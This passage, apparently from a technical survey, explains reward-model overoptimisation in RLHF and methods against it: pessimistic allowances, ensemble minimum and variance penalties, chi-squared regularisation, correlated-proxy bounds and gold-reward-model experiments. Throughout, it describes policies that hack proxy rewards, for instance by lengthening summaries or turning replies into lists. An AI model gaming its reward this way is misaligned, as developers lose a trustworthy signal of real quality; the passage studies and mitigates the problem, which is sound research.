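Write u(x, y) for the allowance, and suppose that the reward error e lies between −u and u for every response, after subtracting any constant for the prompt. Since r = r* + e, the pessimistic reward r − u satisfies

r* − 2u ≤ r − u ≤ r*

Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the average pessimistic reward, and let π′ be any comparison policy. Then

E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π̂[r − u] ≥ E_π′[r − u] ≥ E_π′[r*] − 2E_π′[u]

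The first step holds because the pessimistic reward never exceeds the true reward, the second because π̂ is optimal for the pessimistic reward, and the third because the pessimistic reward is never more than 2u below the true reward. The same steps work if the developer also penalises every policy by λ times its KL divergence.

The average of u runs over the comparison policy's responses. A policy π_r that maximises the raw proxy reward has a weaker guarantee:

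E_π_r[r*] ≥ E_π′[r*] − E_π′[u] − E_π_r[u]

The last term averages u over the optimised policy's own responses. It tends to grow during training because optimisation favours large positive errors, which can occur only where u is large. The pessimistic guarantee doesn't contain this term, so even very inaccurate scores for gibberish don't affect the guarantee if the comparison policy never writes gibberish.

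In the three-response example, let u be 0.1 for A and B and 2 for C. The pessimistic rewards are then −0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, so the policy always answers B. The guarantee limits its loss relative to always answering B to 0.2, and the actual loss is zero. A policy that maximises the raw proxy always answers C and loses 1 point, and its guarantee limits the loss only to 2.1.

If the error exceeds the allowance on some responses, the loss can grow by E_π̂[max(e − u, 0)], the average excess under the optimised policy. The allowance must therefore cover overestimates on every response the policy might learn to produce, including ones nobody has seen.

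### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

The argument comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove it for tasks with several steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the allowances along the best policy's path. RLHF is the one-step case when each complete response is treated as a single decision.

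They trace the harm to what they call spurious correlation. The policy and the errors come from the same data, so a policy that picks the highest estimate also picks a large error. Suppose one option has a true value of 0.5 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while 100 worthless options appear once each, and every observation has noise with standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 single observations averages about 2.5, so choosing the highest estimate almost always selects a worthless option. The penalised policy instead subtracts an allowance of four standard errors from each estimate before choosing the highest. The allowance is 0.04 for the well-tested option and 4 for each of the others. With a probability above 99 per cent, none of the 101 errors exceeds its allowance, and the chosen option is then at most 0.08 worse than the best.

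Real responses rarely repeat, so the allowance has to generalise between them. When the reward is a linear function of known features φ, Jin and colleagues use

u = c · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = I + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ

The sum runs over the data, and I is the identity matrix. The allowance is small when the data contain many responses with similar features. If each feature marks one option, the allowance for an option seen N times is c/√(N + 1).

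Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to preference data, again with a linear reward, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their pessimistic policy maximises its reward under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. They prove that this policy achieves a nearly optimal rate if the comparisons cover the target policy well enough, whereas maximising the best-fitting reward model can fail. For a neural reward model, nobody has a formula for u with a comparable proof.

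### The minimum and the variance as allowances

Ensembles provide substitutes for u. The minimum rule is equivalent to setting u to the mean score minus the lowest score. The pessimistic reward then does not exceed the true reward if at least one member does not overrate the response. When this condition holds, the loss relative to a comparison policy π′ is at most E_π′[r* − min_j r_j], the average amount by which the lowest-scoring member underrates responses from π′.

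That condition has to hold for every response. If five members' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would still overrate one response in 32. A search over 1,000 responses would find about 31 such responses, though the smallest of the five errors is often small. When members share errors, such responses are more common and the overestimates are larger.

The variance penalty sets u = kD, where D is the disagreement between members and k is a weight. Take five members that agree on A and B, with C again useless:

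| Members' scores for C | Mean | Disagreement D | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × D | True reward with the mean | True reward with the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The last two columns show what the KL-penalised policy attains at λ = 0.25. The mean overrates C by 2 points in both rows, so averaging fails equally in both. In the first row, any weight above 0.31 puts C below B, which removes the fault. In the second row, D is zero, so no weight has any effect.

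At k = 0.5, the allowance in the first row is 1.6, which is less than the error of 2, so the condition for the guarantee fails there, although the policy still chooses well. Meeting the condition would require k to be at least 0.625.

The right weight k on the variance also depends on the units of the scores. If developers double every score, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so they must halve k to keep the same policy ranking. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

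### The distributionally robust reward

Another approach imagines an adversary who can shift weight between the members to lower a response's score, but pays for moving away from equal weights. With J members, weights q_j and a price of 1/η per nat, the pessimistic reward is

min over q of Σ q_j r_j + (1/η) · KL(q ‖ equal weights)

This is the KL-penalised objective turned upside down, so it has the same kind of exact solution. The adversary chooses q_j in proportion to exp(−η r_j), which gives

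r_η = −(1/η) · log E[exp(−η r)]

where the expectation averages over the members. Expanding the logarithm for small η gives

r_η = mean − (η/2) · variance + (η²/6) · third central moment − …

The formula approaches the mean as η goes to zero and the minimum as η grows without limit. For normally distributed scores, the series stops after the variance term, so the variance penalty with k = η/2 is exact.

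For C's scores of 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0, the approximation soon breaks down:

| η | Exact robust reward | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −1.20 |
| 4 | 0.23 | −4.40 |

At η = 2, the variance penalty already puts the score below every member's score, which no reweighting of the members can do. The exact formula for the robust reward has a guarantee close to that of the minimum, because the result exceeds the lowest score by at most (log J)/η, where J is the number of members. If at least one of five members does not overrate a response, the robust reward overrates it by at most 1.61/η.

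Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use this formula to connect the existing rules. They propose setting η to 1/λ, so that the KL penalty also fixes the variance weight at 1/(2λ) and developers have one fewer parameter to tune. With their reward, the exact KL-penalised solution multiplies each reference probability by the harmonic mean of the members' factors exp(r_j/λ). With the mean score as the reward, it uses the geometric mean of the same factors. They also derive, from a Bayesian argument, an optimistic formula that uses the arithmetic mean and therefore raises the reward of uncertain responses.

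Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they link η to λ for simplicity. How strongly to penalise moving the policy and how reliable the reward model is are separate matters. At λ = 0.01 their rule would give a variance weight of 50, and small differences between the members could then dominate the score. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71 per cent, even for normally distributed scores. They still recommend the variance version as a default because, they argue, five members give even less information about the higher-order terms. They illustrate the formulas on one ensemble of ten hypothetical scores and report no training runs, so their work makes the assumptions of each rule explicit but does not show which rule works best.

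Their framework also needs the spread of the scores to match the real uncertainty. Ordinary preference labels make this harder because a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference get the same label. They suggest recording annotators' confidence and training on it. Even then, the adversary can only choose among scores that the ensemble's members give, so if all members score C at 2, the robust reward is 2 at every η.

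### An adversarial reward model and the supervised loss

The adversary can instead choose from all reward models that fit the comparisons reasonably well, whether or not anyone has trained them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that maximises

min over r of η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + preference loss of r

Here η sets the trade-off between the reward and the fit to the data. The adversary looks for a reward model that gives the policy a low reward relative to a baseline policy but still fits the annotators' choices. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels the arbitrary constant in the rewards for each prompt.

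The guarantee assumes that the class of reward models contains the true reward, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the comparisons cover the target policy. The bound on the loss relative to that policy then shrinks as 1/√N with the number of comparisons N, so four times as many labels halve it. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. This factor arises because, under the Bradley-Terry model, large reward differences produce nearly unanimous choices, so their exact size is hard to estimate.

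Solving this problem directly would be impractical, but under further conditions the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The problem then reduces to minimising the direct preference optimisation loss plus η · λ times the usual supervised loss, −log π(y | x), on responses from the baseline policy. In practice these are the responses that annotators preferred.

A small example shows why adding the supervised loss helps. Suppose responses a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers a to b. Direct preference optimisation lowers its loss by reducing the probability of b relative to a. Once b has probability zero, the loss is the same however the policy divides the remaining probability between a and c, so the policy may answer c half the time. The supervised loss prevents this by pushing the probability of a to 1. It changes the direction of the gradient on each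 comparison, whereas a larger KL weight would only rescale that gradient.

The reduction requires the class of reward models to behave like a convex set, for instance by containing every average of two of its members. Linear models meet this condition, but the models a fixed neural network can represent generally don't. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs a case without convexity where the combined loss doesn't have the guarantee. The proof doesn't apply to language models, though the supervised term may still help in practice.

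### Chi-squared regularisation

A penalty on the policy can do the work of an allowance on the reward. The chi-squared bound from earlier limits the average error under a policy to ε · √C_π, where ε is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy and C_π = 1 + χ² measures how poorly the reference policy covers π. Suppose the policy π̂ maximises E_π[r] − (β/2) · C_π. For any values of ε, β and C, ε√C is at most (β/2)C + ε²/(2β). Applying this to π̂ and then comparing it with π′ gives

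E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π′[r*] − ε√C_π′ − (β/2)C_π′ − ε²/(2β)

The coverage of π̂ cancels, as the allowance under the optimised policy did before. Choosing β = ε/√C_π′ makes the total loss at most 2ε√C_π′. In the three-response example, ε is 0.2, and the coverage number C_π′ is 2.56 for a policy that always answers B. With the best weight, β = 0.125, the bound is 0.64 and the actual loss is 0.10.

The optimal policy has a different shape from the KL-penalised one. It multiplies each reference probability by max((r − c)/β, 0), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially:

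| Penalty weight | P(C), KL | True reward, KL | P(C), chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.61 | 0.026 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.72 | 0.042 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.577 | 0.41 | 0.064 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.123 | 0.88 |

Equal weights do not make the two penalties equally strong, but the policies' peak true rewards can still be compared. The chi-squared policy peaks at 0.95, when β = 0.41, and the KL policy peaks at 0.716. The chi-squared policy also overoptimises as β shrinks, and its true reward falls to 0.49 by β = 0.02.

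*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* turns this into a method, χPO, which changes one line of direct preference optimisation by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Its guarantee assumes that the policies available to training include the optimal one and that the rewards they imply have a bounded range. The loss then scales with √(C_π′/n) for n comparisons. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, the loss depends instead on the worst coverage among all the policies that training could produce.

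The experiment used the Reddit summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. Win rates against a baseline were:

| KL or chi-squared weight | Passes over the data | χPO | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better in the other rows, where the penalty is too low or training runs too long. Part of this advantage reflects a stronger penalty, since χPO stays closer to the reference policy at the same penalty weight.

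Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same idea without training. For ordinary best-of-n they prove that the loss relative to a comparison policy is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

C_π′/n + √n · ε

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. More draws make it likelier that the sample contains a good response, but they also give the reward model more chances to err. Even at the best n, the loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), and a matching counterexample shows that this rate is the best possible for best-of-n under the same coverage assumption. If the comparison policy never raises any probability by more than a modest factor, best-of-n achieves the faster rate, proportional to ε.

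Their alternative first draws n responses and uses their scores to find c. It then draws a fresh set, accepts each response with a probability proportional to max((r − c)/β, 0), and returns the first one accepted. The loss is at most a constant times ε√C_π′ if β is well chosen, and this guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows. The developer sets the strength of optimisation through β and the computing budget through n, whereas in best-of-n, n sets both. In the three-response example, the true reward under best-of-n falls after n = 8, while under this method it settles near 0.94 at β = 0.25. On grade-school maths problems, Huang and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of their method levelled off.

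### Proxies with a known correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) assumes that a developer knows roughly how well the proxy tracks the true reward on ordinary responses, but nothing about other responses. It represents this knowledge as a correlation κ > 0 between the two rewards under the reference policy, and defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes under typical human driving, yet a policy optimised for speed did worse than human drivers. This definition is narrower than overoptimisation. The three-response policy at λ = 0.25 is overoptimised, but it does not count as reward hacking because its true reward of 0.41 still exceeds the initial 0.39.

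The guarantee follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Let σ_r and σ* be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The remainder can change by at most √χ² of its own standard deviations, which gives

true gain ≥ (σ*/κ) · (proxy gain/σ_r − √(1 − κ²) · √χ²)

The training objective is therefore the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_r · √(1 − κ²) · √χ². The penalty is zero when the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward, and close to σ_r · √χ² when the correlation is weak.

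Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train instead against the worst true reward that has the given correlation. Writing g for the proxy gain divided by σ_r, their bound is

true gain ≥ σ* · (κg − √(1 − κ²) · √(χ² − g²))

Subtracting g² tightens the bound, because a policy change that raises the proxy cannot also raise the uncorrelated remainder. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − κ²)/κ, which is 0.48 at κ = 0.9 and 3.2 at κ = 0.3. In five control environments, their policies had higher worst-case rewards than policies trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

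Both bounds are close to the actual gain in the running example, where κ is 0.92. For the KL-penalised policy at λ = 0.5, the first bound guarantees a true gain of 0.29 and the second guarantees 0.325, which is the actual gain. The second bound is exact here because, with three responses, the mean, variance and correlation leave only two possible true rewards, and the actual one is the worse of the two.

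The guarantee depends on κ, however, which developers can estimate only from responses with known true rewards. In the running example, a sample that does not include C gives an estimated correlation of exactly 1, so the penalty disappears.

### Penalties from the reward model's internal features

The reward model's hidden layers may show that a response is unusual even when its score does not. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce one hidden layer of the reward model on typical responses. The network's squared prediction error on a new response serves as the allowance, because the network predicts much less accurately on unfamiliar responses. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest value of proxy reward minus a multiple of this error. This reverses an exploration technique in which programs receive a bonus for reaching states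 that a network predicts badly.

The assumption is that the reward model goes wrong mainly on responses with a high prediction error. For a linear reward and under strong conditions on both networks, Yu and colleagues prove that the expected advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least as √(log n). They tested the method on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained the prediction network only on grade-school maths. Accuracy with 512 draws was:

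| Selection rule | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On grade-school maths the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak from 79.3 to 82.6 per cent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most predictable answer (last row) worked almost as well as the penalty on the first task and better on the other two. Much of the benefit there came from relying less on a poor reward model rather than from finding the particular responses it overrates. The choice of features also mattered. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead gave at most 74.9 per cent on grade-school maths with 512 draws.

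Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use hidden features to judge individual training updates. Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample several responses to a prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each score. The sign of the result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from wrong signs. For a reward model with a linear final layer, they calculate the smallest change in that layer's weights that would flip the sign:

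Δ = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group average

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − τ/Δ, where τ is the size of change to guard against. If two responses both have an advantage of 1 but lie at distances 2 and 10 from the average, their radii Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With τ = 0.05, the first keeps 90 per cent of its advantage and the second keeps half. If τ exceeds Δ, the factor is negative and training pushes the response in the opposite direction.

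The certificate covers changes to the final layer and does not guarantee anything about true reward. If the hidden features reflect a mistaken preference for long answers, the sign can be robust to these changes and still be wrong. In experiments on summarisation and everyday instructions, with a larger reward model as the true reward, the method had the highest win rate in most settings among methods that included an ensemble variance penalty. It does not require an ensemble or the reward model's training data.

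### The cost of avoiding unfamiliar responses

All these penalties can reject good responses just because the reward model was trained on few like them or the reference policy rarely produces them. Suppose C in the running example were an unusual answer with a true reward of 2. The members' scores of 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 would average to exactly that, but the variance penalty would still favour B and lose one point of true reward. Yu and colleagues make this objection to the chi-squared method for best-of-n, which penalises departures from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. They think a penalty on individual responses rejects fewer good ones, though theirs also treats unfamiliarity as a sign of error.

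Some loss of reward is unavoidable. Suppose the reward model scores C at 2 and the developer cannot tell whether its true reward is 0 or 2. A policy that answers C with probability q and B otherwise loses q points relative to B in the first case and 1 − q relative to C in the second. Whatever the method, one of these losses is at least 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any method, some combination of proxy and true reward forces a loss of at least a quarter of ε√C_π′. The chi-squared guarantee of 2ε√C_π′ is eight times that limit. Jin and colleagues prove a similar optimality result for linear problems, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

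These results concern the worst case. A developer who had correct probabilities for C's true reward, and cared only about the average, would choose C whenever its expected reward exceeded 1. Pessimism is for developers without such probabilities. It keeps the loss small relative to policies that the data cover well, but allows a larger loss relative to policies that the data barely cover. Developers who optimise the raw proxy make the opposite trade-off.

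New labels reduce the conflict. If annotators judge C and find it excellent, the allowance for it shrinks and the same pessimistic rule selects it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* notes that collecting feedback during training can reduce overoptimisation for this reason, although it is often too expensive. Disagreement and prediction error can help developers decide which labels to pay for. Developers can add the allowance to the score when choosing responses to label, and subtract it when training the policy.

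## Experiments with a simulated true reward

The guarantees for pessimistic rewards depend on errors that developers can't measure, because only people can judge the true reward and one overoptimisation curve takes thousands of judgements. Researchers avoid this cost by simulating the true reward. They take a large reward model, call it the gold reward model, and treat its scores as correct by definition. A typical experiment has four steps:

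1. The reference policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.
2. The researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels.
3. They optimise a policy against one proxy or an ensemble of proxies.
4. They score the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model at many stages of optimisation.

The gold model can easily score any response, so the researchers can plot both rewards against the KL divergence and see where the two rewards start to differ.

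### The original curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

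Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold reward R followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

They fitted the coefficients a and b separately for each method and proxy. The term a · d gives the same square-root growth as the earlier Gaussian example, where random errors lower the slope but never make it negative. The term with b produces the decline. Doubling d quadruples this term for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning it multiplies the term by only 2.6 if d starts at 10. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy.

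Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no equally good formula for the proxy reward.

In both methods, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while in reinforcement learning, a hardly changed. A larger proxy therefore mainly reduced the loss from further optimisation. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a difference, but training on the same ones four times did not.

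A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n chooses among the reference policy's own responses, so its divergence grows only with log n. With PPO, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more similar when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A divergence of 10 nats can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, even though the KL bounds are the same for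 both.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at any given divergence but did not improve the gold reward. It also made training converge sooner, so its effect on the gold reward resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Later tests of the curves

Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in true reward with openly available models. They had only enough compute for 12,500 samples per prompt in best-of-n, so they had to flip a quarter of the preference labels to make the fall visible. Drawing those samples for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours.

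The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from direct preference optimisation and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. These data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not establish the exact shape of the curve.

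Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment on a larger scale and studied how the number of comparisons limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used up to 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a limit for an idealised case in which each response's true reward is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ:

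gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that a response is relevant to the prompt. The KL part is the square-root limit from the earlier section. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. At best, the policy can pick the highest-reward relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of a set of normal variables grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, which this model represents only crudely, through p.

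For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward over all values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. The researchers found each peak with the gold model, which developers do not have, and did not train policies or test ensembles.

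### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues used the same design to test ensembles. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences. They trained the proxies on responses to 46,000 instructions, either with correct labels or with 25 per cent of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five members, and the baseline was the average result of optimising against each member alone.

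With the 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n, all three combination rules raised the final gold reward, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 70 to 75 per cent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. The mean overoptimised with noisy labels but still gave a higher final gold reward than the single models.

With PPO and no KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then gained much less gold reward. This is compatible with the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, since a policy trained on a better reward can be optimised further before training has to stop.

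Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward, which depend on where the scale's zero is set. The next table gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's policy had a higher gold score than a single model's policy, with 25 per cent label noise. A share of 50 per cent would mean that the two policies won equally often.

| Rule | Best-of-n, 7M proxy | Best-of-n, 44M | Best-of-n, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 1.3B |
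|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging the ensemble's rewards alone provided most of the benefit. In PPO with the smallest proxies, the average did no better than a single model, and the whole gain came from the variance penalty. Using the ensemble's minimum reward worked about as well as the variance penalty, with 58.3 per cent for best-of-n at 44 million parameters and 57.9 per cent for PPO at 7 million.

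Disagreement between the ensemble members helps to explain the difference in PPO. When Coste and colleagues trained on the mean reward, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold with noisy labels and almost threefold with correct ones. When they added the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20 per cent with noisy labels. Training on the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this.

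Ensembles with four members did noticeably better than those with three, but a fifth member added little, as the formula for effective ensemble size predicts when errors are positively correlated. Most weights on the variance worked well. The benefits persisted with 35 per cent label noise and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

Validation loss poorly predicted which single reward models would lead to overoptimisation. Training a policy against the ensemble member with the highest validation loss did not cause overoptimisation, while training against some members with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, but most of their data points were averages over several seeds.

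Random label noise may make ensembles look better than they would with human annotators. All five members were trained on the same flipped labels, yet they disagreed more from the start than members trained on correct labels. This suggests that members with different seeds fitted the noise differently, so much of the error it caused was specific to one member. Consistent biases in human labels would instead add to the error that all members share.

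### Pretraining seeds and faults that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on real data, so annotators' habits could affect every member of an ensemble. They studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. They used human preferences for the first two tasks and, for the third, pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other. Their T5 reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The gold model was a larger T5 model trained on the same data and used only for evaluation.

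The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. On Reddit summaries, the 25 largest had an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 points on average, compared with 1.96 under models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 under models with other pretraining seeds. Nearly a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with a different pretraining seed, and the rest could still include errors common to all 25.

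Ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining seed, not only in fine-tuning seed. With 3-billion-parameter members and the mean rule, the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat the reference policy's summary 90.0 per cent of the time when the pretraining seed varied, compared with 87.3 per cent when only the fine-tuning seed varied and 85.3 per cent for a single model. For the best of 32 assistant replies, the corresponding rates were 81.6, 80.5 and 77.9 per cent. The mean rule usually did at least as well as the more conservative rules, though they were slightly ahead with the smallest models on Reddit summaries.

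In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each KL penalty weight λ. The gold rewards for Reddit summaries, using the mean rule, were:

| Reward model size | Reward model or ensemble | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | Single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220M | Five fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220M | Five pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
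| 770M | Single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770M | Five fine-tuning seeds | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770M | Five pretraining seeds | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3B | Single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3B | Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3B | Five pretraining seeds | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, lowering λ to 0.01, the weakest penalty, causes overoptimisation in every case, but varying the pretraining seed makes it less severe. At 770 million parameters, only the ensemble with different pretraining seeds still improves at this penalty. At 3 billion, both ensembles clearly beat a single model but hardly differ at equal λ. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the two ensembles at equal KL divergence, and the one with different pretraining seeds did better.

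Ensembles helped little on news summaries, because every reward model could be satisfied by very short ones. This was one of five faults that Eisenstein and colleagues found in whole ensembles:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists, although only 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
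- The longest sequence that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers, which made them less specific.

Annotators had slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer or copied more of the original post, and optimisation greatly exaggerated both preferences. The preference for lists did not appear in the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

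Eisenstein and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who saw overoptimisation disappear. The studies differ in models, tasks and training, so no single cause is certain, but the labels probably matter. Coste and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on labels from a consistent gold model, with random noise added, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements with systematic preferences that all ensemble members could learn.

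### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need five times the memory of one, which is a serious problem during PPO because they must run alongside the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared separate models with two designs that share most of their parameters. In one, all members share a transformer but each has its own final layer. In the other, each member also has a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared transformer.

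Developers can also avoid running an ensemble by averaging the weights of several trained models into one, or by estimating uncertainty from a single model's last hidden layer. In the table, M, L and A are the sizes of the transformer, a head and an adapter, and k is the number of ensemble members.

| Design | Parameters in memory | Transformer runs per response | Source of uncertainty estimate |
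|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | k | Differences between whole models |
| LoRA members | M + k(L + A) | k | Differences between adapters and heads |
| Shared backbone | M + kL | 1 | Differences between heads |
| Weight average | M + L | 1 | None |
| Last-layer uncertainty | M + L, plus one matrix | 1 | Distance from the training data |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested three-member ensembles built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In best-of-n, the ensembles of separate models and of LoRA adapters had the highest win rates. In PPO, the separate models did not fit in memory, and the LoRA ensemble did best. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 and the shared-backbone ensemble 4.20, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance. The LoRA ensemble needed a backbone that was already fully fine-tuned,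 because adapters alone did not turn a language model into a good reward model.

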